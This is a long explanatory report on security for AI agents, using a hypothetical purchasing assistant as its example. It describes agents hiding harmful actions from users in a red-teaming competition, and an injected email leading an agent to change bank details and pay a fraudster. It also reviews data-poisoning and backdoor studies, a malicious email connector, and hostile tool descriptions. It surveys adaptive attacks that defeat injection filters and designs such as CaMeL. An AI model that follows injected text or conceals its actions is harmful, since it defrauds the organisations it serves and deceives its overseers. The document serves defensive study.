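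The classes overlap. The update agent's deletion of the logs is also a privilege failure, because the agent had permission to delete them and acted on a request from someone outside the privileged IT group. The overlap does little harm, because a manager can turn each class into a question about her own system and answer it without knowing any attack techniques.

The procurement scenario is the closest match in these documents to the purchasing assistant, and the agencies call it a confused deputy. They add that the attacker's actions appear in the logs under a trusted agent's name, which delays detection. Giving the assistant its own account, as NIST's draft profile recommends, is therefore less useful, because the company still can't see that a stranger's email led to an order unless it also records what the assistant had read.

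### How low is low-risk?

The agencies say organisations "should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's edition of the guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), last modified in September, keeps that advice. The agencies also suggest considering whether a repetitive task needs an agent, since dropping a low-value process may be safer than automating it.

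Other passages are more permissive. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend introducing agents in phases, giving them more access and independence as people learn the agents' limits. They conclude that organisations should *begin* with low-risk tasks, which a company could read as permission to move on to riskier tasks later.

The purchasing assistant might start by comparing invoices with orders and pointing out discrepancies, then prepare payments for the manager to approve, and finally pay small invoices by itself. On the strict reading, the company should probably stop before the last step, because payments are neither low-risk nor easy to reverse. On the looser reading, the company could take that step if the earlier steps went well. On either reading, the agencies want the system's designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions need human approval.

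The strict reading is the better default for now. The agencies acknowledge that gaps in current evaluation methods make reliably validating an agent's security "nearly impossible". If so, a few months without incident are weak evidence that the assistant is ready for more authority, particularly if no capable fraudster has tried to deceive it. But under the strict reading, the company gives up much of the time it hoped to save. A manager who approves hundreds of correct payments may also stop reading them closely, so her approval provides less protection than it seems to.

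### Do agents need a security discipline of their own?

The Five Eyes agencies want organisations to handle AI within their existing cybersecurity frameworks, not as a "separate or standalone discipline". They point out that AI systems run on ordinary software, hardware and networks, and face many of the same threats as other systems. Their own scenarios support this view, because they involve excessive access, stale permission checks and poor separation between systems. These were problems long before AI agents, and a competent security team knows how to fix them.

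The same document also contains many of the arguments against this view. The agencies write that governance designed for people does not always suit agents, and that an agent may respond differently to identical prompts. They recommend ATLAS and OWASP's work for threat modelling, but later warn that ATLAS and OWASP's 2025 list for language models may miss attacks unique to agents. That warning was already a little dated, because OWASP had published a separate list for agents and MITRE had been adding agent techniques to ATLAS, but it is still fair about delegated authority.

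CAISI's request drew more than 80 substantive comments with a range of opinions, according to *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026). The Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, presented agents as an evolution of AI, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops standards for digital identity, called identity infrastructure a "critical and underexamined dimension" of agent security. Its comment suggests unfinished work in an established field more than a need for a new field.

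The Box Commons, a little-known group, took the opposite position in its *Comment on NIST CAISI RFI 2025-0035* (2026). It called NIST's framing "dangerously incomplete" and argued that behavioural safety should be a distinct security domain, because a technically secure agent can still cause catastrophic harm through its behaviour. The court rulings, insurance exclusions and state laws it cited are good evidence that an agent's behaviour can create legal and financial risk, but they don't show that a separate discipline would manage that risk better.

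Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) report in NIST's *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* that commenters saw novel threats and thought existing cybersecurity principles were still relevant but needed adapting. The commenters were self-selected, so their responses are better evidence of the arguments being made than of what most practitioners believe.

The Box Commons is right that access controls aren't enough, since a false invoice can be under the spending limit. But human clerks receive false invoices too, and companies deal with them through ordinary finance procedures. A separate team for AI could easily make this worse, because the security team would look after the accounts, the AI team would test the model, and each might assume the other was checking who got paid. The agencies therefore have the better argument about who should be responsible. The security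 team will still need specialists who can test how a model responds to hostile text and badly chosen targets, since few of its existing procedures cover this.

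## Protecting training data, models and third-party components

The company that uses the purchasing assistant built very little of it. A developer trained the model on text from a vast number of web pages, and strangers may have written the connectors that link it to email and accounting software. An attacker who tampers with one of these parts can influence the assistant before the company switches it on.

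### Poisoned training data

Data poisoning means adding or changing training data so that a model learns what an attacker wants. It can give the model a bias, such as a preference for one supplier's products, or a backdoor. A backdoor is harmful behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger, like the phrase that made the tampered assistant approve any invoice.

*AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and five partner agencies, describes two cheap ways to poison public data. Some datasets are lists of web addresses instead of copies of the pages. If a listed domain has expired, an attacker can buy it and put up new content, which later users of the list will download. Controlling enough pages to poison a dataset often costs about $1,000, and for one dataset it cost as little as $60. The other method is to edit Wikipedia shortly before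 one of its twice-monthly snapshots, so that the snapshot captures the edit before a volunteer reverses it. The agencies cite an estimate that attackers could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way.

The agencies recommend that whoever compiles a list of web addresses record a hash of each page, a short code computed from the content that changes if the content does. Anyone who downloads the page later can recompute the hash and discard the page if the hashes don't match. The agencies also say Wikipedia could randomise the order of its snapshots, or freeze edits until volunteers have reviewed them.

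Both defences need a trusted version of the data, which doesn't exist for a general crawl of the web. The NSA and its partners suggest relying on crawled material that appears on many different sites, since an attacker would have to poison many of them. They advise organisations that can't check crawled data properly not to use it for now. Most developers of large language models can't realistically follow that advice, because they need more text than trusted sources can supply.

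### How many poisoned documents are enough?

In October 2025, a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data. If that were true, large models would be safer, because even 0.1% of their data is an enormous amount of text. The team trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), for *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They gave each model about 20 tokens, or fragments of words, per parameter, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount.

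The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data at random. Each document contained ordinary text, then a trigger, then several hundred random tokens. A model that learned the pattern would write normally until the trigger appeared, then produce gibberish. The researchers ran each combination three times, training 72 models in total.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents and worked with 250 at every model size. The team measured success by the increase in perplexity after the trigger. Perplexity is higher when text is less predictable. An increase of 50 meant noticeably damaged text, and the increases exceeded 200. The largest models were not protected by being trained on more than twenty times as much clean data as the smallest. For a 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

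The result has important limits. The gibberish that the backdoor produces is only a nuisance, and Anthropic restricts the finding to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive post-training, the further training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, more training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that switched a model from English to German.

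Even so, the study undercuts advice that the NSA and its partners published five months earlier. Their guidance suggests adding clean data to "outnumber" the poisoned samples until the model "forgets" them, provided the poisoned samples are few. But 250 documents are very few, and outnumbering them did not help. When Souly and colleagues poisoned the data for a later stage of training, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 also made little difference. The German experiment suggests that developers would do better to finish training on trusted data than to dilute untrusted data, although nobody has shown that this reliably removes backdoors.

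### From web comments to an agent's commands

This work left open whether an outsider can get poisoned text into training data and whether the poison can make an agent act. Two studies in 2026 examined these questions.

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) considered an attacker who poisons training data by posting comments on other people's websites. They found comment sections on 3.4% of about 182,000 pages from a public crawl. They simulated the attack by replacing real comments with their own text in stored copies of the pages. The software that extracts text from web pages kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those got through the filters that developers use to remove poor-quality text. Multiplying the three percentages gives a chance of about 0.13% that poison aimed at a random page ends up in the training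 data.

At that rate, an attacker who wants 250 poisoned documents has to target about 190,000 pages, which is feasible with automated commenting. However, the planted comments averaged fewer than 40 words, while the documents in the 2025 study averaged 1,680 tokens and served only the attack. Matching their effect may therefore take many more than 250 comments. Graf and colleagues also found that poison in online advertisements doesn't reach the training data, because text extraction leaves the advertisements out.

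Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a much more dangerous backdoor in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, then used clean post-training to turn the models into agents that run commands on a computer. When a poisoned agent encountered the trigger, it was supposed to download a script from the attacker's server and run it. The attacker could change that script at any time without modifying the model again.

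One trigger was a rare string, which the attacker would have to place somewhere the agent would read it. The other was any file path containing "anthropic". Such paths can appear naturally on a targeted company's computers, so the victim's own request can set off the attack. The table shows how often the finished agent produced the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts, a measure more favorable to the attacker than a single attempt.

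| Model size (parameters) | File path trigger | Rare string trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Without the trigger, the agents almost never produced the command, and they matched clean models on tests of ability. The most effective poison was ordinary-looking documents, such as forum answers and notes on software changes, that stated the rule as a fact. Imitation chat transcripts showing an assistant obeying the trigger were far less effective (3.2% for the largest model with the file path). This makes filtering harder, because a developer can search for stray chat transcripts much more easily than for one false statement in a technical note.

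However, the attack required many poisoned documents, since a poisoning rate of 0.1% here corresponds to about half a million. With 2,500 documents and the rare string, the largest model produced the command for only 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run. The 250 documents that were enough to make models produce gibberish may therefore be far too few to take over an agent.

The two studies also found opposite trends with model size. Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one company over a rival. After post-training, under 15% of the effect remained in their larger models, compared with about 40% in the smallest. Hu and colleagues found that larger models were more vulnerable. The studies used different behaviours, poisons and post-training, and all of their models were tiny compared with commercial ones, so it's too early to say which trend will hold for the model behind a purchasing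 assistant.

Hu and colleagues conclude that the practical defence is to check an agent's actions before it takes them, for instance by running it in an isolated environment, allowing only approved commands or asking a person to confirm risky ones. The earlier safeguard for payments, which denies the assistant access to suppliers' bank details, works against a backdoor for the same reason.

### Theft of a model's weights

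Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, has the model permanently. A developer that runs its own model can refuse requests and ban users, but those safeguards are "effectively meaningless" once people can run the weights themselves, the cybersecurity professor Justin Cappos told CBS News in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. He was talking about models that developers publish deliberately, but a thief could avoid the safeguards too, and could practise attacks on the copy in private before trying them on a company that uses the original.

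The best-known framework for preventing theft of model weights is a 2024 report by RAND, a US research organisation, which warns that avoiding significant security gaps is "highly challenging". It identifies 38 distinct ways to attack and defines five security levels, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*. The levels correspond to increasingly capable attackers, from opportunistic criminals to the best-resourced states. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), published in May 2026, is a first version of a standard for the top level. A year earlier, Thiergart (2025) wrote in *Security* that her task force aimed to give US laboratories the option of reaching that level within three years.

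Developers appear to be well short of it. A newsletter article, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, puts the leading companies at about level 3, which should stop criminal groups and dishonest employees but not states. This is one publication's judgement, not an audit. The article also describes a reported breach in April 2026, in which unauthorised people used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview model. Using a model without permission is less serious than copying its weights, but the case suggests a developer's security also depends on its contractors.

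A company that rents a model over the internet has no weights to guard unless it trains a model further on its own data, such as invoices. Attackers can sometimes extract that data from the trained model.

### Unsafe model files and the limits of signatures

Companies that run a model themselves usually download it as a file. Some file formats can hold program code as well as weights, and the code runs when somebody loads the file. An attacker who puts malicious code in the file therefore gains access to the computer before the model produces any output.

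The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) and agencies from seven other countries, including Japan, South Korea and Singapore, expanded their guidance on AI supply chains in March 2026. New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC-NZ) published it as *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026). The agencies recommend model file formats that contain only weights and can't run code, and say these rarely have significant downsides. They don't recommend relying on model-sharing sites to catch malicious files, since research in 2025 found that some still got past those sites' security checks.

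A weights-only format removes the hidden program but not a backdoor in the weights. Buyers often look to digital signatures for protection against such backdoors. The publisher computes a hash of the file and signs it with a secret key, and anyone can verify the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature proves that the file has not changed since the holder of the key signed it.

A valid signature doesn't prove that a model is safe. A developer who didn't know that the training data was poisoned could sign the resulting model, and the signature would be valid. The agencies acknowledge in NCSC-NZ's edition that verification doesn't cover changes made before publication. A thief with the secret key could also sign a malicious file. And the signature covers the file, not the copy of the weights held in memory while the model runs. In *Hands Off*, Stojaczyk and Tinoco (2026) used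 a malicious software module to rewrite a model's weights in a graphics processor's memory and corrupt the model's answers. They work for Stealthium, which sells a product to detect such tampering, and they ran the attack in their own laboratory, so their demonstration is evidence that the attack is possible but not that it's common.

The NSA and its partners recommend keeping a signed provenance log of where data came from and how it changed, which people can add to but not delete from. If a source later turns out to be poisoned, the developer can find every model that used it. But an accurate log doesn't guarantee safe data, since it would correctly list a real news site as the source of a poisoned comment posted there. The agencies also want model providers to certify that their data is free of known compromised material, but a provider could honestly do so even if the model had a backdoor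 that nobody had found.

A backdoored model can pass every ordinary test. The eight-country guidance suggests comparing the outputs of several models trained on different data, since a backdoor in one would probably make its outputs differ from the others. The purchasing company could have a second model read each large invoice and have a person check any invoice where the two models' outputs differ. This costs more, and it works less well if both developers trained on the same poisoned pages.

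### Malicious connectors and tool descriptions

Connectors receive much less scrutiny than models before an agent uses them. In MCP, the program that offers tools to an agent is called a server, although it may be a small program on an employee's computer. The employee finds it in a public registry and installs it with one command. The agent's software then starts the server, requests a list of its tools, and adds their names and descriptions to the model's input.

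An attacker can hide malicious behavior in the server's code. When the purchasing assistant uses an email tool to send a message, the server can send it and also copy it to a stranger. The model works correctly and receives a normal confirmation, so better training or input filtering would not help.

A tool's description can also contain an attack. Suppose the company adds a currency converter whose description ends with an instruction to forward each invoice to an "audit address" before any payment. The employee may see only the tool's name in a menu, but the model receives the whole description, even during tasks that involve no foreign currency. If the model follows the instruction, it forwards the invoices with the company's own legitimate email tool. This is a form of prompt injection, and a scan of the converter's code would miss it because the instruction is plain English in the description.

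In September 2025, the security company Koi Security found a malicious email server in npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages. Its developer had copied the code of a genuine project by the email service Postmark and published it under the same name, postmark-mcp. His first fifteen versions worked properly, but version 1.0.16 added one line of code that sent a blind copy of every email to an address he controlled.

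Estimates of the damage vary. The Hacker News (2025) gives a total of 1,643 downloads, while Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* reports Koi's figures of more than 1,500 downloads a week and hundreds of developer workflows. The number of downloads may differ from the number of victims, since one person may download a package several times or never use it. Koi also wrote that developers had come to trust the package as part of their daily work. But according to The Hacker News, its creator uploaded it on 15 September and released the malicious version two days later, so people apparently trusted it more for its name than its record.

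The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi contacted him, but The Stack reported that anyone who had already installed it still had to remove it and change any passwords or keys that their emails might have revealed. Postmark said it had "absolutely nothing to do with this package" and had not yet put its own server on npm. A user could therefore have avoided the fake by asking Postmark where to find its real server. Checking a signature would have helped only if the user knew whose signature to expect.

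### Inventories and pinned versions

Companies that used postmark-mcp had to find every copy, which is difficult without a list of what each agent runs. Koi's co-founder Idan Dardikman said in ITPro's *A malicious MCP server is silently stealing user emails* that such servers "don't appear in any asset inventory". He has a product to sell, and "any" is surely an exaggeration, but an employee who installs a free connector bypasses the purchasing process that would normally create a record.

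The eight-country guidance asks organisations to require and maintain two lists. A software bill of materials names the code libraries in a product. An AI bill of materials covers the model, including its sources of training data and known limitations. Neither format was designed around an agent's tools, so the purchasing company would need to add some entries of its own:

| Component | What to record | What the record makes possible |
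|---|---|---|
| Model | Developer, exact version, hash if it is a file | Repeating the tests when the version changes |
| Training data | Sources the developer has disclosed | Asking the developer about a source that turns out to contain poison |
| Connector | Package name, publisher, exact version, hash | Finding every copy after a warning |
| Tool descriptions | The full text the company approved | Blocking a changed description before the model receives it |

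An inventory helps against a malicious package only after someone has found the problem and published a warning. Snyk's notice *Malicious Package Affecting postmark-mcp package* (2025), dated 26 September, listed no CVE number, the identifier that many security tools use to look up known flaws. A company whose tools searched only for CVE numbers could have had the package in its inventory and received no alert.

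Version pinning means fixing the exact version of a component, so that the agent's software doesn't install a new one until somebody approves it. A company that had pinned postmark-mcp at version 1.0.15 would not have received the extra line. Pinning works best with a hash, which reveals whether the file behind a version number has changed. But pinned software also misses security fixes, and a company that first installed version 1.0.16 would have pinned the malicious code.

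A waiting period before installing updates is a reasonable compromise. Snyk's notice came nine days after the malicious version, so a company that delayed ordinary updates by two weeks, with exceptions for urgent security fixes, would have been warned in time. Waiting only helps if somebody else examines new versions promptly, as Koi did here. An attacker who expects the delay can also write code that stays inactive for a month.

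Pinning doesn't work for a connector that runs on its supplier's computers, because the supplier can replace the code without the company installing anything. The company can still compare the tool descriptions with its saved copies each time the agent connects. It can't check the code this way, so when deciding what to send, it should assume that the supplier, or anyone who breaks into the supplier's systems, can keep a copy.

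## Prompt injection and the defences against it

The fraudster's email is an indirect prompt injection. Defences that try to keep a model from following hostile text have mostly failed against attackers who adapt to them. Designs that limit what a deceived model can do have held up much better, but they make the agent less useful and don't always stop it from paying a false invoice.

### From an email to a payment

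Suppose the purchasing assistant still has permission to edit supplier records. The manager asks it to pay the invoices due that week, and the email tool returns every new message. The model's input now contains the manager's request and all the emails, including the fraudster's email asking the assistant to update the supplier's bank details before payment.

If the injected sentence has no effect, the model might next request the matching order from the company's records. If the injection works, it instead outputs a call to the tool that edits supplier records, with the fraudster's account number filled in. This call looks like every other request from the model, so the software can't detect from its form that anything is wrong. The software runs the call and adds the confirmation to the model's input. The assistant then pays the invoice and accurately reports to the manager that it has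 paid twelve invoices.

A defence can filter the email before it reaches the model, train the model to respond to it differently, or check permissions before the model's tool call runs.

### Hostile text in memory

An injection can have a delayed effect. Even if the company removes the permission to edit supplier records, the fraudster's email may still lead the assistant to save a note in its memory that this supplier has confirmed new bank details. When the task ends, the email drops out of the model's input. A month later, the manager asks the assistant to fill in a payment form for the same supplier, and the software gives the model the note as one of the assistant's own records. This is memory poisoning, in which hostile text from one task influences a later one. In its questions for the May working session on the Cyber AI Profile, NIST (2026) gave it as an example of a risk that agents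 introduce.

The delay makes the attack harder to deal with. A mail filter checks the email only when it arrives, and deleting the email later doesn't delete the note. An investigator will find no hostile message in the log of the payment task. Unless the software records where each note came from, the model also receives the fraudster's claim in the same form as something the manager told the assistant.

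The company could therefore record each note's source and always treat notes based on outside text as outside text. It could also limit what the assistant may save. For example, the assistant does not need its own copy of bank details, which belong in the supplier record, where two employees have to confirm a change.

### Why the cure for SQL injection doesn't carry over

The attack in the earlier example, typing a database command into a web shop's name field, is called SQL injection. Parameterised queries prevent it by sending the name as a value, separately from the command, so security professionals may expect someone to find an equivalent fix for prompt injection.

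David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), considers that expectation dangerous. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, he explains that a database processes commands and values differently, so developers can enforce the boundary between them. A language model has no such boundary because it only predicts the next token from the text so far. Training and labels only add a distinction that the underlying technology doesn't make. He concludes that prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated" in the way SQL injection can be.

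David C prefers to describe a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A company that thinks of its agent this way will ask what an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools, and then restrict them, whereas a company that thinks of prompt injection as a coding flaw will buy a product that claims to fix it and regard the matter as closed. If the remaining risk is too high, David C suggests that the task may not suit a language model.

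He also passes on a rule from an online discussion that when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A supplier can't order payments from the company's account, so the assistant shouldn't be able to either while it is reading a supplier's email. This would stop the fraud, but it would also prevent the assistant from doing most of its job.

"May never" is a prediction, and someone could still build a model that keeps instructions and data apart. SQL injection was public knowledge in the 1990s, but attacks peaked around 2010, after many websites had come to depend on databases without protecting them. David C is more worried that there will be a similar wave of breaches in the meantime, as companies add language models to most of their software.

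### Measuring attacks with AgentDojo

To compare defences, researchers need to count successful attacks. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) simulates an office workspace, a Slack messaging account, a travel agency and an online bank. It contains 97 ordinary tasks and 27 attacker goals, and pairs every task with every goal in the same environment to make 629 test cases. In the bank, for example, the user might ask the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, while an attacker plants text instructing it to send as much money as possible to another account.

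AgentDojo produces three figures:

- benign utility, the share of ordinary tasks the agent completes when nobody attacks
- utility under attack, the share of test cases in which it completes the user's task without harmful side effects
- attack success rate, the share of test cases in which it carries out the attacker's goal.

Ordinary code calculates all three by inspecting the simulated accounts afterwards, for example to check whether money has moved. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using another language model as the judge because the injection might fool it too.

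The attack success rate means little without the other two figures, since no attack can succeed against an agent that does nothing. *CapLite* (2026) reports, for example, that a defence called DRIFT stopped every attack on only four of the small models in the study, and on those four the agent completed fewer than 10% of its tasks under attack.

In 2024, no model completed more than two-thirds of the tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark, even without an attack. Attacks against the best agents succeeded in under 25% of cases, and a filter cut that rate to 8%. More capable models tended to be easier to attack, partly because weak models often failed at the attacker's task too. The benchmark has since grown to more than 900 combinations of task and attack, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026).

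Testing an agent against a fixed set of attacks soon overstates its security, because developers can prepare for those attacks. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by NIST's AI centre, CAISI, demonstrated this. CAISI staff tested an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the models that had best resisted AgentDojo's attacks. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Working with the UK AI Security Institute, they developed new attacks for this model on some of the workspace tasks and tested them on the rest. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three environments, so an attacker may not need to know much about the target company.

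That model is long out of date, and the 81% is not evidence about current ones. The comparison still matters because both tests used the same model and differed only in the effort put into the attacks.

### Low success rates and repeated attempts

The earlier sum for an attacker who sends a thousand emails follows a general formula. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

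1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If each prompt injection attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. With a 0.5% chance per attempt, the figure is about 39%.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but real attempts often aren't. CAISI tried attacks with five goals, ranging from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate per attempt was 57%. If each attempt had an independent 57% chance, success within 25 attempts would be practically certain. The actual average after 25 attempts was 80%, because the goals differed greatly in difficulty and repeating an attack that almost never works doesn't help much. Putting an average rate into the formula therefore tends to overstate the attacker's chances.

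Attackers can learn from their failures, which makes later attempts more likely to succeed. They may be able to practise in private on the same model that the company's agent uses. If they have to practise on the agent itself, their failures can give them away, so David C recommends watching for failed tool calls.

CAISI's separate results for each goal are also more useful to a company than the average, because an attack that rarely succeeds can still deserve attention if it would empty the company's bank account.

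### A competition against 13 models

The best public evidence on how well models resist creative human attackers comes from a competition run in late 2025 by the AI security company Gray Swan. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, a summary by the US centre CAISI, emphasises that participants found at least one successful attack against every model.

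In most of the 41 scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent both took a harmful action and hid it from the user in its final message. The harmful actions resembled the agent's ordinary work. For example, an agent sorting email might mark a message about an urgent contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The purchasing assistant faces a similar problem, because a payment to a fraudster looks much like any other payment. Attacks succeeded most often against agents using tools like the assistant's, at 4.8%, compared with 3.1% for agents that operate a computer through its screen and 2.5% for coding agents.

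The headline rates leave out many harmful actions because most attacks also had to stay hidden to count. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only about half of these met the other requirements. A company that loses €9,000 is harmed even if the assistant mentions the payment. The attempts also include rough drafts, since participants could revise an attack as often as they liked. When Dziemian and colleagues reran finished attacks that had worked on Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again on the same model, so a fraudster with a working email has much better odds than 0.5%.

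On the other hand, participants could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which tool call they had to cause, while a real fraudster would have to guess both. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. They did not test attackers who adjust their approach over several exchanges, as someone posing as a supplier easily could. Most of the models also ran with extended reasoning switched off, and newer versions have since replaced many of them.

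Choosing a model carefully makes a difference, as the highest attack success rate was seventeen times the lowest. Claude Opus 4.5 resisted every attack in 24 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards its result. General ability was a poor predictor of resistance, since the link between them was weak and not statistically significant. Attacks that beat the most resistant model worked on each of the others between 44% and 81% of the time, while none of the attacks taken from one of the least resistant models worked on the most resistant one. One family of nearly identical attacks succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models, which suggests that models from different developers share some of the same weaknesses.

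Developers increasingly cite tests like these in the system cards and technical reports they publish with new models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, describes Gray Swan's competition as a recurring event, with five rounds between early 2026 and August. Reflection and other developers also co-sponsored a public contest against complete agent products, in which Reflection entered its model. Such tests are more informative than a fixed benchmark, but results from different rounds aren't directly comparable if the scenarios and attackers have changed. A company comparing two system cards should check how many attempts each figure allows, whether the attackers could adapt, and whether the developer tested the bare model or a product with its safeguards on.

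### Prompts, training and filters under adaptive attack

Many of the defences that are easiest to deploy try to make the model less likely to follow hostile text, or to detect that text in the input. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve such defences, some against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get forbidden output. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but attacks designed for each defence raised the rate above 90% for most of them.

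They used several methods. In one, a search method, a language model generates many versions of an attack, a program scores how close each came to succeeding, and the best versions become the starting point for the next round. They also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants. The table gives the results of the search method against defences for agents.

| Defence | How it works | Attack success |
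|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text so that the model can tell the user's request from outside material | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to ignore injected instructions | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Use a separate model to flag suspicious text | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Also uses a separate model to flag suspicious text | 71% |
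| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and looks for the same tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

AgentDojo's standard attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the two prompting methods, and 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign, according to its developers. Filters failed largely because the successful attacks looked like ordinary office messages, so a filter strict enough to block them would also have blocked much legitimate mail.

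The tests were hard because the attackers had plenty of computing power and the search program had access to a filter's confidence score for each attempt. A fraudster writing to one company has neither advantage. However, the human participants had only limited information and feedback, and as a group they succeeded in all of a selected set of cases, while the search method succeeded in 69%. Nasr and colleagues caution against using the figures to rank the defences, since they tested each in its own setting.

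They still see a use for filters, which are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attacks, probably most of what a company receives. The gap between models in the competition suggests that training also helps. But neither is a good reason to give the agent more authority. Even if a filter blocks 99% of known attacks, the company knows little about how it will perform against someone who has studied it.

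NIST's suggestions for the Cyber AI Profile combine the two approaches by including input cleaning and the separation of text from different sources, as well as strict checks before any tool call or sensitive action. The test results suggest that most of the effort should go into the checks.

### CaMeL: a plan the email cannot change

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) assumes that some hostile text will always influence the model. It proposes that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful consequences. The paper says a general-purpose agent is unlikely to meet this standard with current models, so it looks for more restricted agents that can.

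CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich introduced in 2025, is the most thoroughly studied design of this kind. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes its parts in detail. In the purchasing assistant, it could work as follows:

1. The planner is a model that receives the manager's request and the descriptions of the tools, but never the email. It writes a short program in a restricted form of the Python language. The program fetches new invoices, extracts the supplier, amount and due date from each, looks up the supplier's bank account and pays what is due.
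2. The interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. Only the interpreter can call tools.
3. When the program needs a fact from an email, the interpreter passes the email to the quarantined reader, a second model that has no tools. The reader returns a value, such as an amount of €4,200.
4. The interpreter stores the value with tags that record where it came from and who may read it. The planner doesn't see the value.
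5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, which is a piece of code that examines the call, its contents and their tags, and then allows or denies it.

The fraudster's sentence now reaches only the reader. The reader may well follow the sentence, but it can't edit a supplier record, and the program has no step that does. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) calls this property control-flow integrity, meaning that outside text can influence which planned steps the agent takes but can't add new ones.

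The fixed plan is not enough by itself. If the planner's program took the account number from the invoice, the fraudster could supply his own and receive the money without changing any step. The policies are there to prevent this. One might deny any payment to an account number whose tag shows that it came from an email. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) tested CaMeL with its policies switched off, and 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against one model. With the policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack.

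CaMeL gives an agent something like a parameterised query. The command is complete before any outside text arrives, so an email can only fill in values. This puts the missing boundary between commands and data in the software around the model, where David C recommends putting safeguards. A name typed into a web form is usually harmless once the database treats it as a value, but a false amount in an invoice can still change how much the company pays.

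### What CaMeL costs and what it misses

Researchers agree that CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks in current benchmarks, but they disagree about how much it reduces an agent's usefulness. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its task performance as comparable to that of an undefended agent. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a much larger loss. In its AgentDojo test of CaMeL, none of the 629 attacks succeeded, but only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks were completed. The paper's own system, also called SecureClaw, completed 59 and let a few attacks through.

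CaMeL also needs more computation. On a typical AgentDojo task in *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), it used about 2.8 times as much input text and 2.7 times as much output text as an agent with no defence. With the small models in *CapLite*, it used 3.3 times as many tokens in total, and 20 of 13,935 attacks succeeded.

Several of these figures come from papers proposing rival designs, and their researchers had little reason to get the best out of CaMeL. The SecureClaw test also needed adapter software to connect CaMeL to the benchmark, which may have lowered its score. The true penalty for using CaMeL probably varies a great deal with the model and the task. A company would have to measure it on its own invoices and shouldn't assume it will be small.

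CaMeL works badly when the task itself is to follow outside instructions. In one AgentDojo task, the user tells the agent to read a file and do exactly what it says. With the policies off, the planner sometimes wrote a program that could run any tool the file named, which gave control back to whoever had written the file. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports that two attacks succeeded in CaMeL's original evaluation. One was a quirk of the scoring, and the other was a payment directed by a document, which CaMeL's designers consider out of scope. An invoice also directs a payment, so the purchasing assistant's task is close to this excluded case. CaMeL can ensure that the money goes to an account on file, but it can't verify that the company owes it.

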